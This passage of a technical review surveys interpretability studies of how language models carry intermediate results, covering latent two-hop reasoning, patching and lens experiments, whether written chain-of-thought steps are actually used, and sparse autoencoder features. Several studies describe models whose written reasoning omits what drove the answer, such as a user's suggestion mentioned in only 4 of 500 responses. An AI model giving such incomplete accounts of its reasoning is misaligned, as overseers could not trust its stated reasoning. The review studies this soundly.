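| Intermediate, end of its description | 63.1% (6.3) | 75.2% (6.0) | 48.7% (8.2) |
| Intermediate, last token | 67.8% (13.2) | 59.8% (9.8) | 17.7% (21.1) |
| Answer, last token | 56.5% (18.8) | 22.7% (20.7) | 18.3% (18.0) |

In the last column, if the intermediate reached the last token at all, it did so at layer 21 on average. When the model answers correctly, the answer has usually appeared by then. The layers that turn a country into its capital may already have run, and the model can't rerun them. Yao and colleagues attribute this idea, "hopping too late", to earlier work by Biran and colleagues.

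Lateness explains only some of the failures, though. In most of the questions in the last column, the intermediate never appeared at the last token. In the middle column, it often appeared early, but the model still failed to produce the answer. Yao and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak. Qwen2.5-7B doesn't fit that explanation easily, since the intermediate was detectable at the last token more often in the middle column (63.7%) than when the model answered correctly (52.9%).

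The detection method found the answer for only 56.5% of the questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly, so failing to detect the intermediate is weak evidence that it is absent.

Attempts to repair the failures are more informative. Back-patching copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position, so the model runs the layers in between again. It worked better for the questions in the middle column. For those in the last column, copying the state from the end of the description to the last token usually worked better. This fits the view that the intermediate had formed but had not reached the place where the model would use it. But a copied state may also contain part of the answer, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the timing or the route caused the failure.

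### Swapping a concept without its answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) addresses the problem of hidden answers by looking for internal values that a model can put into words, use in reasoning and pass to many different computations. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain, but the experiments on intermediates don't depend on that comparison.

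Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. It measures how a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final hidden states at that position and later ones, then averages over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

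Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's output matrix gives one vector for every word. For example, $v_{\text{spider}}$ is the direction that on average makes the model more likely to output "spider", now or later.

In one prompt, the model has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of $v_{\text{spider}}$ and $v_{\text{ant}}$ the hidden state contained and exchanged the two amounts:

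$$h' = h + (c_{\text{spider}} - c_{\text{ant}})(v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}})$$

If the amounts $c_{\text{spider}}$ and $c_{\text{ant}}$ are 5 and 1, the edit adds four units of "ant" and removes four units of "spider", leaving the rest of the state unchanged. Swapping the two amounts at every position changed the answer from 8 to 6.

On 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate for a random one from the same category made the expected new answer the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To test whether the vector for "ant" already contained some of the answer "6", the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers where the two edits worked. If it did, both edits would work at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17%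 earlier. This is good evidence that the models compute the intermediate first and then use it to find the answer.

Another experiment compared what a probe can read with what the model uses. For each intermediate, the researchers took the average hidden state over prompts that imply it in different ways, and subtracted the average for all intermediates. They then split this probe direction into a part built from 25 lens vectors, which typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. These are the results for 90 questions:

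| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| The lens part of the probe directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so we would expect the lens part to have some advantage. Even so, most of what the probe captured about the intermediate contributed little to the answer.

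A value that the lens can read may also affect the model's output on one task but not on another. Sonnet 4.5 was given passages in Spanish and other languages, and the lens showed the name of the language whatever the task. When this value was changed from "Spanish" to "French", the model named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model evidently had another way to keep track of the language, which testing a single task would not have revealed.

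A good intermediate should also work in several different second steps, just as a value for the wet road should affect answers about both cars and snails. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent as expected. But across 16 kinds of questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when it was twice as strong. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, which appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap.

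None of these questions is about causes. The method works on single-token concepts, so it would suit the sentences in which volunteers wash the street or a storm hits the town, since "wet" and "dry" are probably single tokens in most models. It would not directly capture a disease whose name takes several tokens. Claude's weights aren't public, but outsiders can apply the lens to open models, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does with a small example.

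### More than two steps

The Anthropic researchers followed two intermediates in one pass by giving Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the lens readout first, followed by 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and the answer, 49, in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that these were the depths at which the values mattered. A step-by-step calculation requires this order, but the experiment covers only one type of arithmetic problem.

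In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) studied longer chains. They wrote family stories such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", with 100 stories for each length from two to ten steps. They then asked models with up to 14 billion parameters how the first and last person were related, to be answered in a single token.

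In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers for short stories began to appear several layers earlier than correct answers for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference and did poorly at every length. Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story and patched back the original hidden states, one layer and position at a time. In longer stories, information about the changed relation generally spread to later words at earlier layers than in shorter ones.

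This suggests that some models use more of their layers for longer chains, though Curth and colleagues call the evidence limited. They didn't look for the intermediate relationships. If a model works out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter before reading about Elizabeth's son, it should represent "daughter" along the way, but the need for extra layers doesn't show that it does.

The evidence was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on these stories. Information about earlier relations moved into the hidden states of later family words, as expected if the models combined relationships while reading. Models with all their weights retrained used more layers for this than models with changes only in the attention modules, but did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps, longer than any in training. Family relations, like state capitals, follow from definitions and facts rather than causes.

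### Why a long chain may leave few intermediates

A model can work through a longer chain of steps by running several times before it answers. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examines CODI, a method that trains a model to produce a series of hidden vectors instead of writing out its reasoning. The paper uses a three-layer transformer with six such vectors, so the computation spans more than one forward pass.

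The task starts with $s_1 = x_1$ and repeats the rule

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For example, with the inputs 7, 9 and 4, the intermediate $s_2$ is 64 and the answer $s_3$ is 57. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 14 and 7.

In problems of this length, $s_2$ could be decoded from all six hidden vectors. To test whether the model used it, Liang and Pan corrupted the second input and restored the original hidden state at one place at a time. Restoring it after the second layer, just before the hidden vectors began, brought accuracy back to 100%. Restoring the first hidden vector recovered about 80% and restoring the second about 70%, but restoring later ones recovered nothing.

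In another test, however, Liang and Pan let the answer position read only one of these places, and any one of the first four vectors was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The third and fourth vectors therefore seem to hold a usable copy of $s_2$. Restoring just one of them may have failed because the others still contained the corrupted value.

With three steps, both intermediates could be decoded, but with four to 31 steps, only the last one or two could. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate could no longer be decoded.

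They explain the difference by how much information each step erases. Multiplying by 25 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 gives 25 for any odd number and 0 for any even one. After such a step, only whether the earlier result was odd or even still matters. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and so erase some information, while multiplying by 41 erases none. In the original task, a model can therefore often get the answer from the last few inputs and very little information about the rest. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a task without arithmetic, where they could control how many steps erased information.

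Causal rules can erase information too. In the rule W = R or S, rain doesn't affect whether the street is wet once somebody has washed it. A model could ignore many early events in a long chain of such rules and still usually be right. An experiment that looks for early intermediates should therefore use cases in which changing the early event changes the final answer.

### Chains that continue on the page

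Models can also spread their reasoning over several forward passes by writing intermediate results down. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) gave four models of up to 14 billion parameters facts and rules about letters, such as "if F and K, then E". The models wrote out each deduction with the facts and rule it used. Nguyen and colleagues patched activations between prompts with different facts or rules. They found some attention heads that read the facts and rules, and others, mostly in later layers, that select which fact or rule to use next.

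Removing about 3% of the attention heads reduced the share of correct steps to nearly zero, from about 65% in Qwen3-8B and 50% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. Removing the selected heads also hurt performance on a test of general knowledge more than removing random heads did, so the selected heads are not used only for deduction.

These rules look like the equations of a causal model, but a valid deduction can run from effect to cause, as in "If there is smoke, there is fire." The experiment also doesn't show a long chain of deductions within one pass, because each deduction becomes part of the text the model reads before making the next.

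Writing out steps seems to reduce what a model has to hold internally. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes another experiment, which removed the ten most active lens directions at each position in Sonnet 4.5, except those for words the model was about to say. Removing them across a wide band of layers cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. On school maths problems, the model lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly.

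## Testing whether written reasoning steps carry the intermediates

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose a model writes, "It rained, so the road was wet. The tyres were worn, so the car skidded." The intermediate W, the wet road, appears in the text, and the model could use it from there in later steps. But the model may have already computed the answer "skidded" while processing the question, and the sentence about the road would then only justify that answer.

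*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) names two possibilities: a model may reach its answer first and then write an explanation (think-to-talk), or work out the answer as it writes (talk-to-think). Experiments on this use arithmetic, maths problems, lookup tasks and ethical judgements, but none involves editing a written reasoning step on a causal question.

### When sub-answers appear

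Kudo and colleagues used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", in which every value is a single digit. Three worked examples showed the models that they should first copy the equations, then write B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, and finally A = 6. The models solved nearly all of these problems.

The published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), covers nine models with 3 billion to 34 billion parameters. Kudo and colleagues trained separate linear probes for each token position and layer to predict the values of A and B. The sums in the test problems never appeared in the training problems, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 is 5.

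Before Qwen2.5-7B started writing, the best probe for B was right 50.5% of the time and the best probe for A 17.9%. Accuracy first passed 90% for B just before the model wrote "5", and for A just before it wrote "6". In all nine models, the best accuracy before writing was between 28.9% and 67.4% for B, and at most 26% for A.

The high scores just before a digit are unsurprising, because the model is about to output it. The low scores for A before the writing starts are good evidence that the models did not already hold the final answer, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. The evidence for B is less clear, since 50.5% is well above chance for ten digits. Some models may do part of the addition while reading the question, or the probe may do part of it by combining the two digits. A passage in the 2024 version claims that models systematically solve simple subproblems on first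 reading and then don't reuse the results, but the 2026 version describes only a modest rise in accuracy.

Kudo and colleagues then patched the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, one equation and four layers at a time, with states from a problem that had different numbers. Patching the written steps could switch the final answer to that of the other problem, but patching the question had little effect. Similarly, the sub-answer "B = 5" changed when they patched the copy of "B = 2 + 3" that the model had just written, but almost never when they patched that equation in the question.

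Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written chain faithfully reflects the computation, but the format makes this result more likely. The chain repeats every equation the model needs, so the model can answer with little use of the question. They also kept the written text fixed during patching, so a patch to the question could not change the answer by changing what the model wrote.

Results may also depend on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Their probes could read the final answer from the hidden states far earlier than a monitor could infer it from the text. The gap was largest on easy questions that mainly test recall, while on hard multi-step science questions they found genuine reasoning. A question about rain and skidding is probably closer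 to recall, so a model may well have its answer before it writes anything about the road.

### Rewriting a sentence or hiding it

Another approach is to score each written sentence by its effect on what follows. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They used one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

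Their main method is resampling. They cut the solution off just before a sentence $S$, let the model continue 100 times, and compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep $S$. Because the model often writes much the same sentence again, they count only continuations whose new sentence $T$ differs enough in meaning:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

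Here $A$ is the final answer with $S$ in place, $A'$ is the answer after the replacement, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score is zero if replacing the sentence leaves the distribution of answers unchanged.

A simpler alternative to resampling is to interrupt the model before and after each sentence, making it answer immediately. Calculations matter most under this method, while plans and changes of direction matter most under resampling. One likely reason is that a resampled model can redo a lost calculation a sentence later.

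One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was initially heading for 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five 6s. It overlooked that 6 is 0110 in binary, so the first zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows that accuracy rises sharply at this sentence. The immediate-answer method does not detect the rise, because the model has not yet done the conversion at that point.

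"The road was wet" is more like a calculation than a plan. If a researcher removed it, the model could easily infer it again from the rain. A low resampling score would therefore show that the sentence is replaceable, but the model could still be using it when present.

Bogdan and colleagues also hid sentences from the model by blocking all attention to them from later tokens, then measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. In the base-16 problem, hiding the sentence with the decimal value, 419,430, markedly changed the predictions for later sentences that check this value. This method comes closer than resampling to testing whether the model reads a written intermediate. However, the two methods agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling also captures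 indirect effects. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention also puts the model in a state it never encounters in normal use.

### Steps the answer depends on, and decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step "decorative" if it has almost no effect on the model's answer. They change a step by slightly altering its numbers, then ask for the final result immediately after it. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If $y^*$ is the model's original answer, $s$ the step and $s'$ its altered version, the two effects are

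$$N = P(y^* \mid \text{intact}, s) - P(y^* \mid \text{intact}, s')$$

$$S = P(y^* \mid \text{altered}, s) - P(y^* \mid \text{altered}, s')$$

and the True-Thinking Score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(|N| + |S|)$. $N$ measures whether the answer needs the step, and $S$ whether the step can support the answer without help from the earlier ones.

The second part matters for steps that check earlier work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that altering a check lowers the probability of the original answer only from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact. When the earlier steps are altered, the probability is 0.80 with the intact check and 0.10 with the altered one. Then $N$ is 0.01, $S$ is 0.70 and the score is 0.355, whereas the check would have been classed as decorative if only necessity had been tested.

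Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations. In a post on an earlier version, Zhao, Sun and colleagues also report that 12% of the self-checking steps in one Qwen model and 21% in a Nemotron model scored below 0.005.

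These percentages probably overstate how many steps are decorative. The model has to answer right after the step, so an early step can score close to zero because the model can't finish the problem yet. In the arithmetic task, altering "B = 5" would have little effect if the model could not yet compute A, even though A depends on B. Bogdan and colleagues found the same weakness in demanding an immediate answer, and it fits the finding that later steps score higher on average.

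Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the shortened chain. It kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. This shows that the remaining text was enough to reach the answer. The deleted steps may still have helped the model write that text in the first place: once a chain contains "A = 1 + 5", it no longer needs "B = 5". (Further training on shortened chains cut another model's reasoning on MATH from 732 to 488 tokens with no loss of accuracy. That is a reduction of a third, not the 66% that Zhao and colleagues give.)

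Researchers can also change whether a model relies on a step by editing the step's hidden state. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of low-scoring steps from that of high-scoring ones to get a direction they could add or subtract. When a step contained a planted error, adding the direction could make the model follow an error it had ignored, and subtracting it could make the model ignore one it had followed. The second result is more convincing, because random damage rarely repairs a wrong answer. In the post, Zhao and colleagues report that random directions had far weaker effects in this test.

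### The same step under different interventions

Unlike these scores, the experiment in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) checks for a particular new answer, which makes it the closest match to the road example. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane gave two small Qwen3 models chains of two to six lookups among invented names, such as "The r of X is Y", and had them write down each intermediate name. They then changed one intermediate, either by editing the written name or by patching the hidden states at that name from a run in which the model had written a different one. In both cases, the facts in the prompt determined what the new answer should be.

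| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Editing the written name | 88.2% |
| Patching the written name at layer 8 of 36 | 76.9% |
| Patching the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patching the same states into a random position | 11.3% |

Most of these written steps therefore count as used. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended on them less. Patching succeeded in 68.4% of its two-step problems but only 29.7% of its six-step ones.

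Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps. Patching may understate it, because a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. Even patching the underlying fact failed in 17% of cases, although the answer depends on that fact.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, a paper from Brown University, show how much the choice of intervention can matter. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on sums of two three-digit numbers. To add 111 and 435, the chain reads "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". If they change a 511 to 611, a model that relies on this number should continue with 641 instead of 541. They repeated the test on 256 sums:

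| Change | Next sum follows the changed number |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |
| Second only, with attention patterns from unedited runs | 73.3% |
| Second only, with attention patterns from other edited runs | 14.7% |

Editing only the second 511 suggests that the model mostly ignores this step, but editing both suggests that it always uses it. Kang and colleagues think that the model detects the mismatch between the two numbers and attends elsewhere, perhaps to the original numbers in the question. The last two rows support this, because the model usually follows the edited number when given the attention pattern of an ordinary run. It therefore probably relies on that number when it hasn't been edited.

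The effect of a patch also depends on the layer. Patching the number's hidden state in layers 5 to 19 often produced the changed sum, but earlier and later patches mostly left the original. Late patches probably fail because information about the number has already reached other positions. Kang and colleagues suggest that early patches fail because later layers can still detect the inconsistency and adjust. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup task, by contrast, patches in early layers worked well. The tasks may differ because three-digit sums are easy enough for GPT-OSS-20B to do without the written steps, so it has another way to get the answer.

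When Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after an edit, it usually corrected the error openly. They labelled 60 of these continuations by hand:

| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% |
| Added an otherwise pointless step that cancelled the error | 10.0% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |

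The second and third kinds of continuation suggest that the model had the right answer from another source. An explicit correction is harder to interpret, because the model may have redone the sum, or it may already have had the answer and detected that the written steps were not leading to it. In either case, the correction shows how the model responds to an error, which may differ from how it reasons without one.

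### An influence that the text leaves out

Editing a written reasoning step can't reveal an influence on the answer that the steps never mention. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) looked for such an influence by keeping the written response fixed and changing the prompt. They asked two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, to judge whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user suggested that the writer was.

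The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for the DeepSeek model. A keyword search followed by manual checks found that Gemma mentioned the suggestion in only 4 of 500 responses, and the DeepSeek model in 113. To find where the suggestion took effect, Im and colleagues ran the same response under both prompts and compared the models' predictions for each next token. They then trained a small network to edit the hidden states so that the predictions under one prompt matched those under the other. The most important edits were often at words in the final question, or at line breaks, indents and punctuation.

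Im and colleagues tested these places by patching the models' own hidden states from one prompt to the other. Patching the question and the filler tokens together removed 16.2% of the difference in Gemma's predictions and 19.3% in DeepSeek's, several times as much as patching random positions. Most of the suggestion's effect has therefore not been located. But the result shows that part of it travels through tokens that state no reasoning, so a chain whose written steps all affect the answer may still be an incomplete account of how the model reached it. Im and colleagues did not edit individual reasoning steps, but they suggest doing so in future work.

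### Editing "the road was wet"

Suppose the prompt says that it rained, nobody washed the street and the tyres are worn. The model begins, "It rained, so the road was wet." A researcher changes "wet" to "dry" and lets the model continue.

| What the model writes next | What this suggests | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The car did not skid | The model uses the written step | Replace "wet" with "soaked" instead. The car should still skid |
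| The car skidded, with no further mention of the road | The model ignored the step or silently worked out again that the road was wet | Block attention from later tokens to the earlier mentions of rain. If the answer changes to "did not skid", the model was recomputing the step |
| The road must have been wet, so the car skidded | The model recomputed the step in writing | Repeat the edit with attention patterns from unedited runs |

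If the model still answers that the car skidded after the researcher blocks attention to the rain, it may have settled the answer before it started writing. The researcher could then use probes at the end of the prompt to check whether the wet road or the skid was already decodable there. If changing "wet" to "dry" in the written steps makes the model answer "did not skid", the researcher also needs to test the reverse edit, from "dry" to "wet" in a story where nothing wetted the road, because the word "dry" might make "did not skid" more likely on its own.

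The main difficulty is that the edited sentence contradicts the prompt. Rain wets roads, so a good reasoner should reject "It rained, so the road was dry", just as GPT-OSS-20B usually rejected a wrong sum. For comparison, a second prompt can rule out rain, leave open whether anybody washed the street, and have the model describe one possible day, so that "wet" and "dry" are both consistent with the prompt. If the model follows the edited word here but not in the rain story, it can use a written statement about the road, and the rain in the first prompt probably overrode that statement.

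## Searching for causal and reasoning features with sparse autoencoders

Most of the experiments so far started from a named intermediate, such as Texas or the sub-answer "B = 5", and looked for it inside the model. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose an intermediate first. The autoencoder produces thousands of features, and researchers then try to work out what each one stands for, which could reveal causal intermediates that nobody thought to look for. In practice, they have mostly used autoencoders to look for features of reasoning in general, and one study has drawn a graph of supposed causal links between unnamed features.

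### How an autoencoder learns its features

An encoder turns a hidden state $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active with some positive strength. The $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, written $d_i$ here, is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the rebuilt state. In the version that Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, use, training minimises

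$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could lower this second penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Other versions drop the second penalty, or combine it with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

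Galichin and colleagues trained their autoencoder on layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's output. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which about 85 are active at a time. The autoencoder's reconstructions capture 84.2% of the variance in the hidden states, so a search among its features misses any information in the remaining 15.8%.

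Training a sparse autoencoder favours directions that help rebuild many hidden states with few active features. The objective doesn't refer to meaning or causes, so what these directions represent has to be determined separately.

### A graph of features in GPT-2

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, set out to find which features depend on which during multi-step reasoning. They used GPT-2 Medium and 300 questions from each of three datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) and LogiQA (logic problems). For each dataset they took these steps:

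1. Run every question through GPT-2 Medium and average the hidden states at layer 12 of 24 over all tokens, which gives one vector per question.
2. Train an autoencoder with 256 features on these vectors, keeping only the 13 strongest features for each question.
3. Take the 64 features that are active most often, and learn a graph of arrows between them.
4. Score the graph by comparing the features with the most outgoing arrows to random ones.

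They call the autoencoders "task-conditioned" because the training text consists only of reasoning questions. For the third step, let $C$ be a table with one row per question and one column per feature, and let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of the arrow from feature $i$ to feature $j$. The method looks for the weights that best predict each feature from the others:

$$\min_W \; \|C - CW\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|W\|_1 + \lambda_2\, h(W)$$

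The second term keeps the number of arrows small. The third term is zero only if the graph is a directed acyclic graph (one with no loops), the usual form for a causal model. The resulting graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows.

To score a graph, Meherab and colleagues set a feature $i$ to zero and compute $\Delta_i$, the average change in the predicted values of the features its arrows point to. Because the prediction is the linear formula $CW$, this works out as the feature's total activity times the average weight of its outgoing arrows. A feature with a total activity of 50 and arrows of weight 0.2 and 0.4 has $\Delta_i = 50 \times 0.3 = 15$. The Causal Fidelity Score then compares 20 selected features $c_s$ with 20 random features $r_s$:

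$$\mathrm{CFS} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{s=1}^{20} \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{c_s}}{\max(\Delta_{r_s},\,0.001)},\; 10\right)$$

| Rule for selecting the features | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows in the graph | 5.654 |
| Most variable activity | 3.382 |
| Strongest activity | 2.479 |
| Random choice | 1.032 |

(Meherab and colleagues call the second rule "ROME-style", after a method for locating facts in a model, but they acknowledge that it leaves out that method's interventions.)

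The score of 5.654 provides very little evidence about GPT-2, because the "intervention" takes place entirely in the fitted formula. Nobody removed a feature from GPT-2 and reran the model. The winning rule also selects features by their outgoing arrows, the same arrows whose effect the score measures.

The formula also inflates the score. A random feature without outgoing arrows has $\Delta = 0$, so its pair usually counts as 10, the maximum. If half of the random features had no outgoing arrows and the other half had exactly the same effect as the selected ones, the score would still be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. Meherab and colleagues say that random features often have no outgoing arrows and that many ratios reach the maximum. They conclude that the true score is higher, but also suggest comparing only with random features that have outgoing arrows, which would be a much fairer test.

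The published random baseline is also puzzling. It is close to 1, but comparing random features with one another in the same made-up case would give about 2.75, because a quarter of the pairs would score 10, another quarter 1 and the rest 0. The baseline's mean and standard deviation are also identical for all three datasets, although each dataset has its own graph.

Even if a better experiment produced a higher score, the arrows would not show that one feature influences another. All 64 features describe layer 12, and a change at that layer can affect only later layers during a forward pass. An arrow can only mean that two features tend to be active on the same questions, perhaps because an earlier layer or the text itself drives both.

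The direction of an arrow may not mean much either. Take two features A and B with mean squared activities $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$, and let $r$ be the cosine similarity of their activity across questions. Leaving aside the penalty on weights, the errors for the two possible arrows are

$$A \to B:\; s_A^2 + (1-r^2)\,s_B^2 \qquad\qquad B \to A:\; s_B^2 + (1-r^2)\,s_A^2$$

The error is smaller when the arrow points to the feature with the larger mean square. If features for rain and for the wet road were active on the same questions, this method would choose the cause by comparing their mean squares. With 64 features the calculation is more complicated, but it still uses no information from interventions.

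Meherab and colleagues don't report how many of the questions GPT-2 Medium answers correctly. Miao and Kan found that the model did poorly at choosing between two endings before they trained it on that task. If it mostly guesses on Meherab and colleagues' questions, the graph can't show how it reasons to an answer. Their chart of question lengths also shows almost no words for LogiQA, whose text is in separate fields. If those fields were also missing from the model's input, LogiQA's score (5.771, the highest of the three) came from nearly empty prompts.

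### Choosing features by the text that activates them

Other researchers look for features of reasoning itself. The usual method compares how active each feature is on two kinds of text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, take each feature's highest activation in every passage and compute Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in units of standard deviation:

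$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{ordinary}}}{s_i}$$

If a feature's average activation is 6 on reasoning text and 4 on ordinary text, with a pooled standard deviation $s_i$ of 2.5, then the standardized difference $d_i$ is 0.8, conventionally considered large. Researchers rank the features by $d_i$ and keep the top ones as candidates.

The two kinds of text usually differ in more than reasoning. In one comparison, Ma and colleagues use worked solutions to hard maths problems and general web text, which also differ in subject, style and vocabulary. A search for causal features would have the same problem. If a researcher compared "The road was wet because it had rained" with "The road was wet and it had rained", the top candidate feature might only detect the word "because".

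Galichin and colleagues start from the vocabulary on purpose. They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that are typical of the reasoning and express hesitation, reflection or exploration. Their ReasonScore measures how much of the autoencoder's activity near these words comes from feature $i$:

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = p_i^{\text{near}}\, H_i^{\,0.7} - p_i^{\text{elsewhere}}$$

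Here $p_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's share of average activity from two tokens before such a word to three tokens after it, and $p_i^{\text{elsewhere}}$ is its share in the rest of the text. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature is equally active around all ten words, so a feature active mainly around one word scores lower. Galichin and colleagues inspected the top 200 features by hand and kept 46 whose activity seemed to match uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

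### Steering and swapping the chosen features

Galichin and colleagues then steered the model, which means adding a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model writes. The amount they added was twice the feature's maximum activation. These are the results for three of the features, with accuracy in per cent, on competition maths (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond):

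| Feature added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 12,400 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 12,000 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 14,100 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | 11,100 |

The 13.4-point gain on AIME amounts to only four more problems solved, out of 30. Galichin and colleagues chose nine of the ten features for this experiment because those features had done best on MATH-500, so the gains on that test are partly a result of selection. Most of the 46 features made little difference on MATH-500, and eight made the model worse. The experiment compares steering only with no steering, so it doesn't show that these features work better than an equally large push in a random direction.

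Longer reasoning can't fully explain the better answers. Several features did lengthen the reasoning, but feature 61104, which had the largest gain, shortened it slightly on all three tests.

Galichin and colleagues' best evidence that the features are more than word detectors comes from comparing models. They trained an autoencoder on ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, then continued training it with different combinations of model and text. Only 4% of the 46 features appeared when the ordinary model read reasoning text, and none appeared when the reasoning model read ordinary text. When the reasoning model read reasoning text, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on the order of the training stages. A feature that only detected a word such as "wait" should have appeared in the ordinary model too, since it read the same words. However, the test could have missed such a feature if its direction was different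 in the ordinary model, because a feature counts as present only if the cosine similarity between the directions is at least 0.7.

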